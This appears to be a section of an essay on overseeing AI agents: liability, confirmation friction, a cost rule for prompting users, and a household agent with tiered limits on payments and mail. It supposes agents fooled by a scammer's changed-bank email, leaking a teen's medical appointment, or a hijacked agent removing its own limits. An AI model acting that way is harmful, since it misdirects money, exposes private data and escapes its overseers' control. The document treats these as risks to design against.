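To hold someone liable for an agent's mistake, we first need to know whose agent it was. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) describes a system for scientists who share computers, in which every agent action runs under a user's own identity and can't exceed that user's privileges. The computing centre can then trace each action to a person, but it still has to work out whether that person, the agent's maker or someone else was at fault.

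Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent put up a bond before starting a task and lose it if someone successfully disputes the result. For work passed from agent to agent, they suggest points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. They also warn against adding a person to the chain merely to absorb blame.

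European payment rules offer a simpler model. A company that skips the identity check is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised. By the same logic, a provider that lets an agent pay without asking the user would cover the loss from any mistaken payment. That would give the provider a reason to remove useless prompts and keep useful ones. Compensation works much less well for a leaked medical letter, because the victim may never find out about the leak and money can't undo the disclosure.

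Good checks also cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good. If only premium subscribers got careful review, everyone else's agents would pose a greater risk to strangers as well as to their owners. They propose a minimum level of checking that nobody can skip to save money.

### Friction that makes people think

Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, and Claude Code users do often reject plans. But users review the plan before the agent has opened the mail, so they can't learn from it that an invoice will contain false bank details. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, but people may prefer a design that doesn't help them catch more mistakes.

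Some designers want friction to change how people think while they decide. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish friction that helps people control an impulse, such as a waiting period, from friction that interrupts automatic behaviour. They propose a way to classify designs but don't test whether the designs work.

One form of friction, called a cognitive forcing function, makes people engage with a question before they can continue, for example by writing down their own answer before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such steps reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. But people liked these designs less, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. The users who most need this kind of screen may therefore benefit least from it.

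Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing steps increased over-reliance.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI presented a plan and a draft, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the "what if" group accepted the most, but neither differed reliably from the group that got no questions. Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

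A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for differences between participants, appears to show that looking for assumptions made people less accurate. But it also reverses which tasks people found hard, so the outcome may have been coded backwards. Either way, the experiment shows that a provider can't choose which questions to add to a plan by asking users which ones they like, but it doesn't show that adding questions is better than adding none.

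For an agent that pays bills, a forcing step could require the user to type the amount they expect before seeing the agent's figure. Someone who types €84 and then sees €840 will probably notice the difference. But if every bill required this, people would soon type whatever let them continue.

### More friction where more is at stake

Tomašev and colleagues propose that friction depend on the situation. An agent should work without interruption when a task is not critical or its uncertainty is low. When uncertainty rises or something unexpected happens, the system should require more of the person, such as writing a justification or taking over the step. They want to prevent people from approving things indifferently, while also not wearing them out with false alarms.

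One way to make this precise is to ask the user only if

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *q* is the chance that the user would catch it, *L* is the loss to everyone if it goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of asking. If a prompt takes ten seconds and time is worth €40 an hour, *c* is about 11 cents. The other numbers below are invented, with *q* set at one half.

| | Chance that it is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Average loss a prompt prevents |
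|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mortgage payment to the usual account | 1 in 20,000 | €1,200 | 3 cents |
| Library renewal | 1 in 20 | €1 | 2.5 cents |
| First payment to a plumber | 1 in 100 | €480 | €2.40 |

Of the three, only the plumber's bill is worth a prompt. The mortgage payment is large but nearly certain to be right, and the library renewal often goes wrong but hardly matters. Asking about all three would also make people less attentive, and if *q* fell from one half to one twentieth, the prompt about the plumber's bill would prevent only 24 cents of loss.

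The proposal depends on knowing when an action is uncertain, and the agent's confidence is a poor guide. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An agent that has believed a scammer's email may be completely confident. Facts that the agent can't alter are a safer guide, such as whether the household has ever paid this account and how the amount compares with the last bill.

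### An agent with a household's bank and mail

Suppose a family gives an agent access to its bank account and email. This agent can do more on its own than OpenAI's dots, which must hand control back to the user to transfer money. It takes 300 actions in a typical month.

| Action | Times a month | If it goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort mail, draft replies, add up spending | 200 | Easy to correct, affects nobody else | Runs freely |
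| Move old mail to a bin that keeps it for 30 days | 40 | The family can restore it | Runs freely |
| Pay regular bills, buy groceries | 25 | Limited loss, often refundable | Capped |
| Write to known contacts without attachments | 25 | Nobody can recall it once someone has read it | Delayed |
| Pay a new account, write to strangers, send documents | 9 | May be permanent and may hurt others | Needs a person's approval |
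| Take out a loan, change a password or the agent's own limits | 1 | Large and lasting | A person does it |

If the agent asked before every action, the family would spend 40 minutes a month answering prompts, at eight seconds each. With these rules, they answer nine prompts a month. Even if they spend a minute on each, they save half an hour.

Groceries and regular bills come up too often for the agent to ask about each one, and a cap limits the damage from a mistake. The family might allow €30 per purchase and €100 a day for shopping, and let the agent pay a bill if it goes to the usual account and is within 10 percent of the last one. An electricity bill that has tripled would then go to a person for approval.

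Messages to known contacts are also frequent, but they are harder to take back. Each one waits ten minutes while a second model compares it with what the family asked for, and anyone in the family can cancel it.

The agent needs approval to write to a stranger, even if the message looks harmless, because it has read the family's mail and could reveal any of it. Similarly, in Waghmare and Sufi's system, an agent that has read data in a session needs approval to send anything to a destination that isn't on an approved list. Only a person can change the agent's limits, since otherwise a hijacked agent could remove them.

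Suppose the family's plumber emails a bill for €480 with a note that the firm has changed banks. Because the account number is new, a fixed rule holds the payment for a person to approve, even if the agent finds the email convincing. If the approval prompt showed only the plumber's name and the amount, the family would probably approve it quickly, because they do owe the money. A better prompt would also show that the account differs from the one they paid in March and that the change came only by email. They can then call the plumber on the number they already have.

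The rules could still let the agent tell a grandmother about a teenager's clinic appointment while arranging a visit, because she is a known contact, the message has no attachment, and the second model may not flag it. This would harm the teenager, who never agreed to the use of the agent. The family could prevent it with a hard limit that blocks the agent's access to medical mail, but they would then have to book medical appointments themselves.

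### When an entry gate still earns its place

Most of what this household's agent does needs no entry gate. If the agent can only sort mail and spend €100 a day, the provider doesn't have to predict which families will supervise it well. A gate is more useful where later checks can't contain the harm, such as when a user first connects a bank account or asks to turn off automated review. A later prompt may appear only after the agent has access to the account, or may never appear because the user has turned review off.

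The gate must also test something connected to that harm, and an AI must not be able to pass the test for the user. Proving control of the bank account meets this requirement if the bank checks the person and not just a password that the agent can read. A quiz about the risks probably doesn't meet it. Careful people must be able to pass without much trouble, including those who use a screen reader or lack a particular identity document.

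People who don't pass the screening may turn to a less careful agent, so a provider should offer them a limited version, such as one that prepares payments but leaves the user to send them.

A gate is easiest to justify when completing it produces something useful. A family that spends ten minutes choosing spending limits, listing trusted accounts and excluding medical mail gives the agent rules that will spare the family hundreds of prompts. The provider should suggest sensible starting limits, because people who wrote their own rules in Yan's study mostly put off the decision. It should also test the gate by letting a randomly chosen group of users skip it, with low caps in place, and remove it if their agents do no more harm than those of users who completed it.
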